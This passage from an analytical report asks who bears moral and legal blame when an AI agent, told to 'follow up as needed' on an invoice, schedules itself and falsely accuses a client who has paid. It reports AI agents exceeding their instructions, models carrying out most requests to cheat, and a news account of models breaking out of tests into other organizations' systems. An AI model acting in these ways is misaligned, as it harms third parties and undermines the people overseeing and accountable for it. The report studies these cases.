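The agent's letter doesn't meet Hart and Honoré's conditions. A model isn't a person in the relevant sense, and whether its choices are free is disputed, but the conclusion doesn't depend on either point. A human assistant who made the same mistake wouldn't meet the conditions either. The assistant wouldn't have known that the client had paid, so the act wouldn't be informed. The assistant would also have been working for the user, not exploiting a situation the user had created. The agent's choice therefore doesn't break the causal chain from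 the user as a stranger's free act would.

That doesn't make the user responsible for everything the agent does. On Honoré's account, a sufficiently abnormal event can also limit responsibility, even if nobody chose it, so we have to ask how abnormal the letter was.

Du Bois-Pedain thinks the "free, deliberate, and informed" formula explains decided cases badly. If a doctor treats a stab wound carelessly and the patient dies, the doctor has acted freely, but courts often still hold the attacker responsible for the death. She prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's approach, in which the more "expectable" a later act is, the less likely it is to break the connection between the first person's act and the outcome. Feinberg also considers how strongly the first person prompted the second. If a slight stimulus was enough, the second person's own character explains most of the later act.

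"Follow up as needed" did very little to prompt an accusation. If a human assistant had made it, the assistant's character could be enough to explain it. But the agent's dispositions come largely from how a company trained it and what its harness puts in the prompt, so the explanation has to include the developer. The developer was also much better placed to expect the letter, having seen how the agent behaves in tests.

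### Blame for an earlier decision

A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of a crash, but we still blame the driver for it because they chose to drink. Philosophers call this *tracing*, because it traces blame for a later act to an earlier careless decision. It is the most promising way to blame the user, who had no part in the day-10 run itself.

*Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* makes a similar argument about aircraft. A pilot isn't to blame for an autopilot's failure, but may be to blame for handing over control in conditions where they knew the autopilot made errors.

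Tracing is harder when the person couldn't have foreseen the later act. Everyone knows that drinking makes crashes more likely, but the invoice user had no particular reason on day 0 to think about the client's manager. Du Bois-Pedain explains that it would be unfair to hold someone responsible for a result they can't be expected to foresee, because such a result gives them no reason to act differently.

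Whether the user could have foreseen the letter depends on how we describe it. The user could have foreseen that something might go wrong, but not that the agent would accuse a client who had paid the day before. Honoré notes the problem of deciding whether the type of harm or the specific harm has to be foreseeable. The useful description is probably one that would have given the user a reason to act differently. "Something may go wrong" gives no guidance because it is true of all delegation. "An agent that picks its own recipients may write to the wrong person" would have given the user a reason to name the recipient.

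It also matters whether the earlier decision made the harm more likely. In Honoré's examples, someone who blocks a path and forces a walker onto a dangerous route beside a canal has raised the chance that the walker falls in. But if someone delays a passenger who then dies when a later plane crashes, the delay didn't noticeably raise the passenger's chance of dying in a crash. The vague instruction is more like the blocked path, because it made a misdirected message more likely.

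Under tracing, then, the user deserves some blame, but not much. The user's carelessness was leaving out a few words, and the blame should be proportional to that rather than to the value of the lost contract. The developer deserves more by the same method, because releasing an agent that can write to strangers without checking its facts is a bigger decision, made with more information.

### The responsibility gap

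Some philosophers think that neither the user nor the developer deserves blame in cases like this. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator by providing a manual that describes what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it has a flaw, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible and society bears the loss, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive.

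Matthias argues that machines that learn while in use make such cases far more common. One of his examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The elevator has changed its own settings since delivery, so the manufacturer couldn't have predicted this or described it in a manual for the operator. Errors are also part of how such a machine learns, so the manufacturer can't remove them all in advance. If neither party had enough control, it would be unjust to blame either, which leaves a *responsibility gap*.

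The invoice agent's model needn't learn in this sense, but the agent wrote its own instructions on day 3, after the developer had shipped it and the user had stopped typing. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends Matthias's argument to such agents. Neither the developer nor the user who prompts these agents can predict what they will do, since hallucinations or text injected by a third party may lead them away from the prompt.

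#### Replies that deny the gap

One reply is that people can control whether to sell or use a machine even if they can't predict each thing it does. Someone who knows a machine is unpredictable can foresee that it will sometimes do harm. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that the elevator's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers.

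Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is responsible for what its human writers publish and what its human agents sign. If it could avoid that responsibility by blaming faulty AI, it would have a reason to replace its staff with software.

This is a strong argument about who should pay, but a weaker reply to Matthias, because making a company pay doesn't show that anyone there did something blameworthy. Parents may pay for a window their child broke without having been careless. Matthias could accept Schneier's rule and still say that some harms leave nobody to blame.

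#### Duties assigned in advance

Assigning duties in advance can also fill the gap. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, based on medieval English animal law. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held accountable for them. They compare a low-risk system with a clear owner to a Pomeranian, a riskier one that people still control to a pit bull, which needs closer regulation, and a dangerous one with no accountable owner to a wolf.

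Under such a scheme, an owner can be responsible for the bite without having intended or predicted it. For the invoice agent, the developer could have a duty to make the harness check for payment and show the user every scheduled run. The user could have a duty to review that schedule and correct it when circumstances change. If either neglects their duty, we can blame them for the neglect, even though nobody could have predicted the letter. If both do their part and the agent still causes harm, the harm is an accident, and insurance can cover the loss.

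This answers Matthias in most cases, but only if the agent's owner is still around. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an owner may die while the agent keeps operating. That could easily happen if an agent schedules its own runs with no expiry date.

The invoice case leaves no gap in responsibility. Both the user and the developer could have taken ordinary, easy precautions, and both had reason to do so even if they didn't predict the letter.

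### The nearest human

If people can't blame a machine and don't know who designed it, they may blame the person nearest to it for a failure that person had little control over. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the nearest person protects the system's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made mistakes, including shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also not repaired a recurring fault in the pipes because fixing it meant shutting down the reactor. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read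 "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

The invoice user was even further from the controls than those operators, who were in the room. But the letter carries the user's name, so the client sees the user as the nearest human. *Agents of Chaos* similarly found that people and agents in its laboratory often treated an agent's owner as the responsible party, although the agents didn't reliably act as if they answered to that owner.

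The idea of a crumple zone gives us a reason to ask what the nearest human could see and change at the time, before we decide how much blame that person deserves. It doesn't show that the person is innocent.

### Should the agent itself get a share?

There is a case for giving the agent a share of the responsibility. It weighed the options and chose the letter, and an account of only the user and the developer leaves out the decision that did the damage. Knowing which decision failed also helps people prevent a repeat. If future agents could understand criticism and change their conduct because of it, blaming them might serve some of the purposes it serves among people.

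Assigning the agent a share of responsibility would do little for now, because it has no money or standing to lose. Doing so could also weaken the pressure on people who do. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people who attribute too much agency to AI may excuse harmful outcomes by saying that "the system decided". The user could then forgive their own failure to check, and the developer could describe a missing safeguard as the agent's error of judgment.

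The best solution is to record the agent's choice as a cause without assigning the agent any blame. We can log that the agent chose the recipient and say that it started the letter. The blame for that choice goes to whoever could have prevented it or made it less likely.

### What vague goals do to honesty

Vague instructions can save the user effort, but they can also be a way to get something done without having to ask for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a die-rolling game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls totalled 35, so a participant could gain an extra 25 cents by falsely reporting ten sixes.

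In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it. One group wrote an explicit rule for each number. Another chose one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from. A third only set a goal, by turning a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The second study, with 801 people, let the delegation groups choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results for those who delegated were very similar.

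| How the person gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | About 15% |

The last figure partly reflects how the researchers defined honesty. They counted only one of the dial's seven positions as honest, so people who turned it at random would have seemed honest about 14% of the time. But Köbis and colleagues also compared the size of the numbers reported, and the main findings held.

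The likely explanation is that people dislike giving an order such as "report a six whenever you see a two". The dial let them get the same result while leaving the details to the machine, so they could tell themselves they had never asked for a lie.

But an instruction like "follow up as needed" is in ordinary language, which produced less cheating than the dial did. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, and by their own classification, about 25% of the instructions asked for some dishonesty. They didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans to.

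In this game and a similar one about taxes, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% of them in the die game and 60% in the tax game. These models are now old, so their rates are a poor guide to current agents. But the difference shows that a user who replaces a human assistant with an AI agent may lose someone who would have objected.

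These experiments show that we can't assume a vague goal reduces the user's blame. A landlord who tells an agent to "get the rent by whatever works", hoping that it will frighten the tenants, is at least as much to blame as one who orders the threats openly. But the experiments can't show that the invoice user wanted an accusation without saying so. That user had no incentive to want one, and lost the client because of it.

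### How observers divide the blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in the UK and the US to judge a story in which an AI makes money by hacking bank accounts. The researchers varied how much the human user had decided. Participants rated each party's blame separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the user did | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
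|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| Told the AI to make money; it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| Set no such goal; the AI chose the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The user's blame fell sharply when the AI chose the means, but hardly changed when it chose the goal as well. The invoice case is most like the second row. None of the studies varied who chose when the AI acted, so we don't know whether observers would judge a self-scheduled act differently from one that happens right after a request.

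The researchers then added the developer, who in one version had skipped the safety tests. Participants rated the developer's role in causing the loss about as high as the AI's. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but barely changed the AI's. A different group read that the AI consisted of a language model and a separate tool that carried out its plans. This group gave the user in the second-row case a blame rating of 28 instead of 50, although the user had done nothing different. An observer's view of the invoice user might therefore depend on whether the observer has been told that a separate harness carries out the model's plans.

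Participants also blamed humans more than machines for the same act. When the roles were reversed and a human chose to hack banks after an AI asked for money, the human's blame averaged about 94, compared with 74 for the AI in the original story.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of accidental harm involving AI, such as lost data. The participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it.

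In 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim instead of all going to the company that deployed the AI. The range is wide because these shifts can be counted in several ways. Suppose a juror gives the company 50%, the user 30% and the AI 20%. Splitting the AI's share between the other two in proportion to their shares raises the user to 37.5%, even if the juror's opinion of the user hasn't changed.

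A practical objection to giving the agent a share of the blame is that nobody can hold it to that share, so the blame shifts to others. In the invoice case, part of it could easily fall on the user. Nguyen and colleagues compare this effect to Elish's crumple zone.

### Four versions of the invoice case

Small changes to the facts greatly change how blame should be divided. In the original version, the developer deserves more blame than the user because the developer was responsible for building the missing payment check. The user still deserves some blame for not thinking of the agent when the money arrived.

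If the user had forbidden the agent to contact managers, they have almost no blame for the letter. A specific prohibition in the user's own message was also the most effective safeguard that Köbis and colleagues tried on their models. If the prohibition was lost because the harness kept only the agent's summary of the conversation, the company that built the harness is at fault. If the prohibition was still in the prompt on day 10 and the model didn't follow it, the company that trained the model is mainly at fault. The user might share the blame only if they had seen the agent break such rules before and kept using it.

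*The user had been notified of the day-10 run.* A notice, like a stored prompt, helps only if it is specific. If this one named the manager and the accusation, the user knew on day 9 that the letter was coming and that it was false. The user then deserves a large share of the blame, and it traces to day 9 rather than to the vague words on day 0. In Matthias's terms, a manual transfers control only if it states what the machine will do, and a notice such as "follow-up scheduled" doesn't do that. A developer who buries a clear notice among 50 trivial ones hasn't transferred much control either, and the user who missed it is close to being a crumple zone, blamed for something they had little control over.

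*The product hid its schedule.* Nearly all the blame belongs to the company, because the user had no way to check a schedule they couldn't see. The user bears a little of it, because they knew that "follow up" meant some later action. A line in the terms of service saying that the agent may act later wouldn't change this much. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot designs, found that many users blamed the companies, while others blamed the model or even users, and that disclaimers made responsibility even less clear. That confusion benefits the company, so a disclaimer shouldn't settle the question.

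*The agent ignored a payment notice.* Suppose the bank's message was in the agent's inbox on day 9. The user could reasonably expect the agent to read it, so the user is less responsible. If the harness never showed the message to the model, the harness was badly designed. If the model read the message and wrote the accusation anyway, it acted knowing about the payment, which makes this version the closest to the kind of choice that would shift blame onto a human assistant. The agent can't take that blame, so it passes to the company that trained the model, if the company could have found and reduced the fault. If the company had tested the agent thoroughly, published the error rate and built in a payment check that fails once in 100,000 letters, it would be hard to blame anyone for that one letter. The user would still have lost a client, and someone would have to decide who pays for the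 loss.

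## Whom does the law hold liable for a harmful scheduled action?

Courts order people and companies to pay for harm, not software, which has no money and can't be sued. For the day-10 letter, the possible defendants are the user and the companies that built the agent. The main US and EU liability rules have no specific provision for runs that an agent schedules for itself, so a victim must rely on older law about carelessness, employers and defective products. The agent's choice of time is rarely a separate legal question, but it can affect who pays, mostly because it changes what the user or the developer could have foreseen.

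The user lost a contract over the letter. Suppose the manager believed the accusation and cancelled the client's $10,000 bonus, and the client now wants that money from whoever is liable.

### Negligence

The client's most obvious claim is negligence. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was both the actual and the *proximate* cause of an injury that led to damages. Proximate cause usually means that a reasonable person could have foreseen harm of that kind.

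The client could argue that a careful user would have named the recipients or told the agent when the money arrived, and that the developer was careless to leave out a payment check. The agent's mistake doesn't prove carelessness by itself, since AI decisions, like human ones, are inherently imperfect (Herbosch, *Liability for AI Agents*, 2025). The client has to show what a careful user or company would have done differently. This is difficult while norms for AI safety are still emerging, according to the law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

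The unpredictability behind the responsibility gap also makes foreseeability hard to prove. Some scholars reply that courts need only ask whether the general type of error was foreseeable. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that this test can establish a duty of care, but not that courts can use it to divide the fault.

Self-scheduling affects the developer and the user differently. A developer that lets an agent plan a week ahead can easily foresee that the facts may change during that week, so the delay makes the missing check harder to excuse. The user can reply that they didn't know about the day-10 run and so had no reason to warn the agent on day 9. That reply is much weaker if the product showed them the schedule.

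Courts also often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, so the client would probably add a claim for defamation, a false statement to someone else that damages a person's reputation. That claim could depend on timing, because the client hadn't paid on day 8 and truth is a defense to defamation.

### Blaming the agent in California

In California, neither defendant can plead that the agent acted on its own. Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, added by AB 316, has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in defense that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

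Defendants can still make other arguments, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and blame another person or company. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system. Amendments in September 2025 clarified its effect on defenses and evidence, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature.

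The law doesn't make the client's case easier to prove. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), explains that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claim. The committee also had no example of a defendant winning with the autonomy defense, so lawmakers were acting pre-emptively.

In the invoice case, the user can't escape liability by arguing that the agent chose day 10 by itself, but can use that choice as evidence that a reasonable person wouldn't have foreseen a letter to the manager that day. The client could respond by showing that the agent had written to managers before, or that the user had seen the plan.

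Srinivasan (2026) observes that AB 316 assumes a simple chain in which a developer builds a system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. A self-scheduled run fits the last step poorly, because the user may have directed very little of it. But the user still "used" the AI, so the ban on the autonomy defense applies to them.

### Employers, contractors and frolics

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If a human assistant had defamed the client while chasing the invoice, the client could probably have sued the assistant's employer. A program can't be an agent in the legal sense, so a court would have to extend the rule by analogy or treat the letter as the user's own act, carried out with a tool.

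Yao proposes an analogy to hiring, where liability depends on control. Someone who controls how a worker does the job is usually an employer and is liable for the worker's wrongs, while someone who specifies only the result has hired an independent contractor and generally isn't liable. A user who tells an agent to "follow up as needed" specifies only a result. If the agent then picks a harmful method, Yao would hold the developer or deployer liable for leaving the agent's powers unconstrained, rather than automatically blaming the user.

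A weakness of this analogy is that a victim can sue a careless contractor but not an AI agent. Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place, although the developer is more like the company that sold the contractor a van. That company may be liable for faulty brakes, but the victim has to prove they were faulty.

In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay that, and ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao thinks a general request for access shouldn't authorize such a payment, but a user who knowingly gives an agent blanket power to make contracts may share the fault.

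Employers also escape vicarious liability when an employee goes on a *frolic*, a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. For an AI agent, Yao would check the log for a chain of ordinary steps from the user's goal to the harmful act. Such a chain leads to the letter to the manager, since people do write to managers to get paid. The letter was an unauthorized method of pursuing the user's goal. If the agent had instead spent the day-10 run publishing its views on the client's politics, Yao would call that a frolic, release the user and hold the developer strictly liable, that is, without proof of carelessness.

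Time has traditionally been part of the test for human employees. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's older summary of the law, one factor is whether an act took place substantially within the authorized limits of time and space. An assistant told to contact clients only during office hours might exceed those limits by contacting them at 3 a.m. But the invoice user left the timing to the agent, so the choice of day 10 wouldn't do much to help the user avoid liability under this test.

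### Defective products

Under product liability law, a maker can be liable without having been careless if its product was defective and the defect caused the harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this rule to software. EU member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products that reach the market from that date. One of the directive's recitals, quoted in DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*, treats a developer of AI systems as a manufacturer.

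According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Makers of defective components can be liable too, so a victim might sue both the company that built the harness and the company that trained the model. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* adds that several companies can be *jointly and severally* liable for the same damage, which means the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them.

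The directive exempts manufacturers from liability for defects that appear after sale, but not when the cause is within their control, such as a software update. A developer that still runs the agent on its own servers would therefore have difficulty using the exemption to argue that the agent was fine when sold and that the trouble began on day 3, when it wrote itself a bad prompt. The agent also had a tendency to plan accusations without checking for payment from the start, although this particular accusation came later.

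The directive still wouldn't help the client. It covers injuries, property damage and the loss of data that people don't use for work, as Hennis (2026) explains in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*. A cancelled bonus is lost money, which ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also distinguishes from harm to people. The directive would be much more useful if an agent had scheduled itself to switch off someone's heating in January and the pipes had burst.

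To recover purely financial losses, Europeans generally have to prove fault under national law. The EU proposed an AI Liability Directive to make that easier but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagree about reviving the rules.

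According to a policy brief from interface, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. The act doesn't cover software agents, but a similar rule for them would favor the invoice user, who had even less control over the day-10 run than a passenger has over a self-driving car.

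US product liability developed around physical goods, and software agents complicate it, according to *Agentic AI Part II*, an analysis by the law firm FKKS. Calo thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. US product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses, so the client would face the same obstacle as in Europe.

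### Terms that shift the loss

A developer's contract can require its customers to bear losses. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan does this with losses caused by an AI agent. A similar term could stop the invoice user from recovering the value of the lost contract, but it couldn't defeat the client's claim, because the client never agreed to it.

According to the FKKS analysis quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), such terms between vendors and businesses "do not bind consumers or regulators", and courts may examine a disclaimer closely if the company relying on it designed or controlled the agent in practice. If the terms make the user responsible for everything the agent does, showing that the agent picked the time probably won't help the user. The user would have a better argument if the product had hidden the schedule.

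Liability can depend on an agent's settings as well as its terms. Yao would assign more fault to a user who knowingly switched on an autonomous mode, provided the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. But that wouldn't excuse a developer whose agent took "send replies autonomously" as permission to invent accusations. Yao also raises a legal objection to blanket authorization, doubting that one permission prompt at setup does much once an agent is running on a timer and acting over time.

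| Route | Possible defendant | What the client needs | Does it matter that the agent chose the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | User, deploying business or developer | Carelessness that foreseeably caused the loss | Yes, as evidence of what each could foresee |
| Vicarious liability | User or deploying business | A wrong committed in the course of the work | Not much, if the user left the timing open |
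| Product liability | Makers of the product and its components | A defect and a type of harm that the law covers | Mainly if unsafe scheduling is the defect |
| Contract terms | None; they divide losses between user and developer | Not applicable | Only if the terms make it matter |

### What courts have decided

The best-known rulings don't involve an agent that started a run unprompted. In the Air Canada case, which California's Senate committee used as its example, a passenger asked a chatbot about bereavement fares and got a wrong answer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

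Schneier reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court rejected the defense that users could check the answers themselves. In both cases, though, the system was responding to a question someone had just asked.

PYMNTS describes two American cases that are closer to the situation of AI agents. In one, a court let discrimination claims proceed against the software company Workday, on the theory that its AI screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers using it. Workday could therefore be held directly liable, but the court hadn't decided whether it was. In the other, in March 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from entering Amazon accounts. The account holders had asked it to shop for them, but Amazon hadn't agreed to let it in. The case then went to the Ninth Circuit.

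The Air Canada and Google decisions make it unlikely that the invoice user could escape liability just by blaming the agent, but they don't establish how much an unforeseen self-scheduled act should count against the user. In August 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and into other organizations' systems, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no clear answer to the broader question of who is liable when no human told an agent to act.

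### The dispute in Washington

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he declined to treat AI agents as independent actors. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he compared them to ordinary tools, saying that when a tool carries out a person's instruction, we don't treat the tool as the problem. Hennis reports that Ferguson also said companies had described systems as beyond human control, but audit trails later showed that the systems were following instructions someone had given. These remarks are not a binding rule.

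An audit trail would be less conclusive for the invoice agent, which on day 10 followed an instruction it had written on day 3. We can trace that instruction back to the user's message, but the user had told the agent only to follow up.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House also prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that holding AI's creators liable for their products would do more for safety than anything else. Bessent and Ferguson agree that people should answer for AI, but their statements can apply to different people. In the case of the invoice agent, Bessent's statement applies to the developer, while Ferguson's, taken literally, applies to whoever gave the instruction, and the user gave the only human instruction.

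Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026), published in the online journal *Just Security*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), published in the same journal a month earlier, called for three changes to the law.

One gap concerns intent, since the main US hacking law covers people who "intentionally access" a computer without permission. Law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly equipped for autonomous agents. Weil warned in Stanciuc's report that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

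The invoice case shows another gap. The company that trained the model may have had no dealings with the user or the client, and a different company may have chosen the agent's tools. The client would have to prove that the model company was careless, but that company would hold most of the evidence.

Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm sues AI companies, replies in the Axios article that existing consumer protection and product liability law can address much of the problem. Calo thinks negligence law can push companies toward stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. This reply is convincing in a case like the invoice, where the client can name an easy precaution that somebody left out. It is less convincing when a developer has taken every reasonable precaution and its agent still harms a stranger, because the stranger cannot recover damages for negligence.

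Some proposals in Congress would change that. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that the act would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a narrower bill about failing to put reasonable limits on models' hacking skills. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* on the news site Transformer.

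A rule like the one in the SAFE AI Act would suit the client, who is a third party. The word "unintended" would be difficult to apply, because the developer didn't intend a false accusation but did intend the agent to decide for itself when and how to follow up. A court would have to decide which of these facts determines whether "unintended" applies.

### Standards of care or agency law

Scholars disagree about where a liability analysis should start. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law needs objective standards for AI because programs have no intentions for a court to examine. In their view, a court should ask whether the people who design and use an AI took reasonable care to reduce its risks, and those people shouldn't owe less care because they used a program in place of a person.

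Kolt starts from agency law, so the first questions are what the user wanted, what the agent knew and how far its discretion went.

Ayres and Balkin's approach is more useful for the client's claim. The client was never part of the arrangement between the user and the agent, so what "as needed" meant doesn't matter to the client. Kolt's approach is more useful if the user sues the developer, because that dispute is about whether the agent did the job properly. A court could use both, applying agency law to determine how the agent went wrong and the standard of care to determine who should have prevented it.

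### The client's $10,000 claim

Suppose the client sues in California for negligence and defamation, naming as defendants the user, the company that built the product and the company that trained the model.

The user would argue that a letter to the manager was unforeseeable and that a competent product would have checked for payment. The user might also invoke the protection many states give to good-faith statements between people with a shared business interest. The client could reply that nobody had reasonable grounds for the accusation on day 10.

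The product company would argue that the user set the goal, knew about the payment and could have cancelled the run. It might also blame the model's judgment. The model company would respond that it supplied only a component, and that the product company gave the agent an email tool without a payment check. Under AB 316, the user and the two companies could not argue as a defense that the agent caused the harm autonomously.

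The log would be important evidence for all of them. Yao suggests that if records are missing or selectively designed, a court could draw the inference least favorable to the party that controlled the logging. That party would usually be the product company, which would otherwise benefit from not recording who wrote the day-10 prompt.

The table gives invented figures for how a court that apportions fault might divide the loss if the client proves the claim against all three. In the first version, the user received only a notice reading "follow-up scheduled". In the second, the product showed the user the full letter on day 9, with a button to cancel it, and the user read it and did nothing. The product had no payment check in either version.

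| Defendant | Vague notice | Full letter shown on day 9 |
|---|---|---|
| User | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| Product company | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Model company | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The agent chose day 10 in both versions, but the user's share is $5,000 higher in the second because the user knew the accusation was false and could have stopped it. The product company still pays something in the second version because a payment check would have prevented the letter even with an inattentive user.

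The amount the client collects from each defendant may differ from these shares. California generally makes defendants jointly liable for financial losses, so the client could recover the whole $10,000 from the product company, which would then have to pursue the other two for their shares. If the user had no money, the companies could end up paying the user's $7,000 as well.
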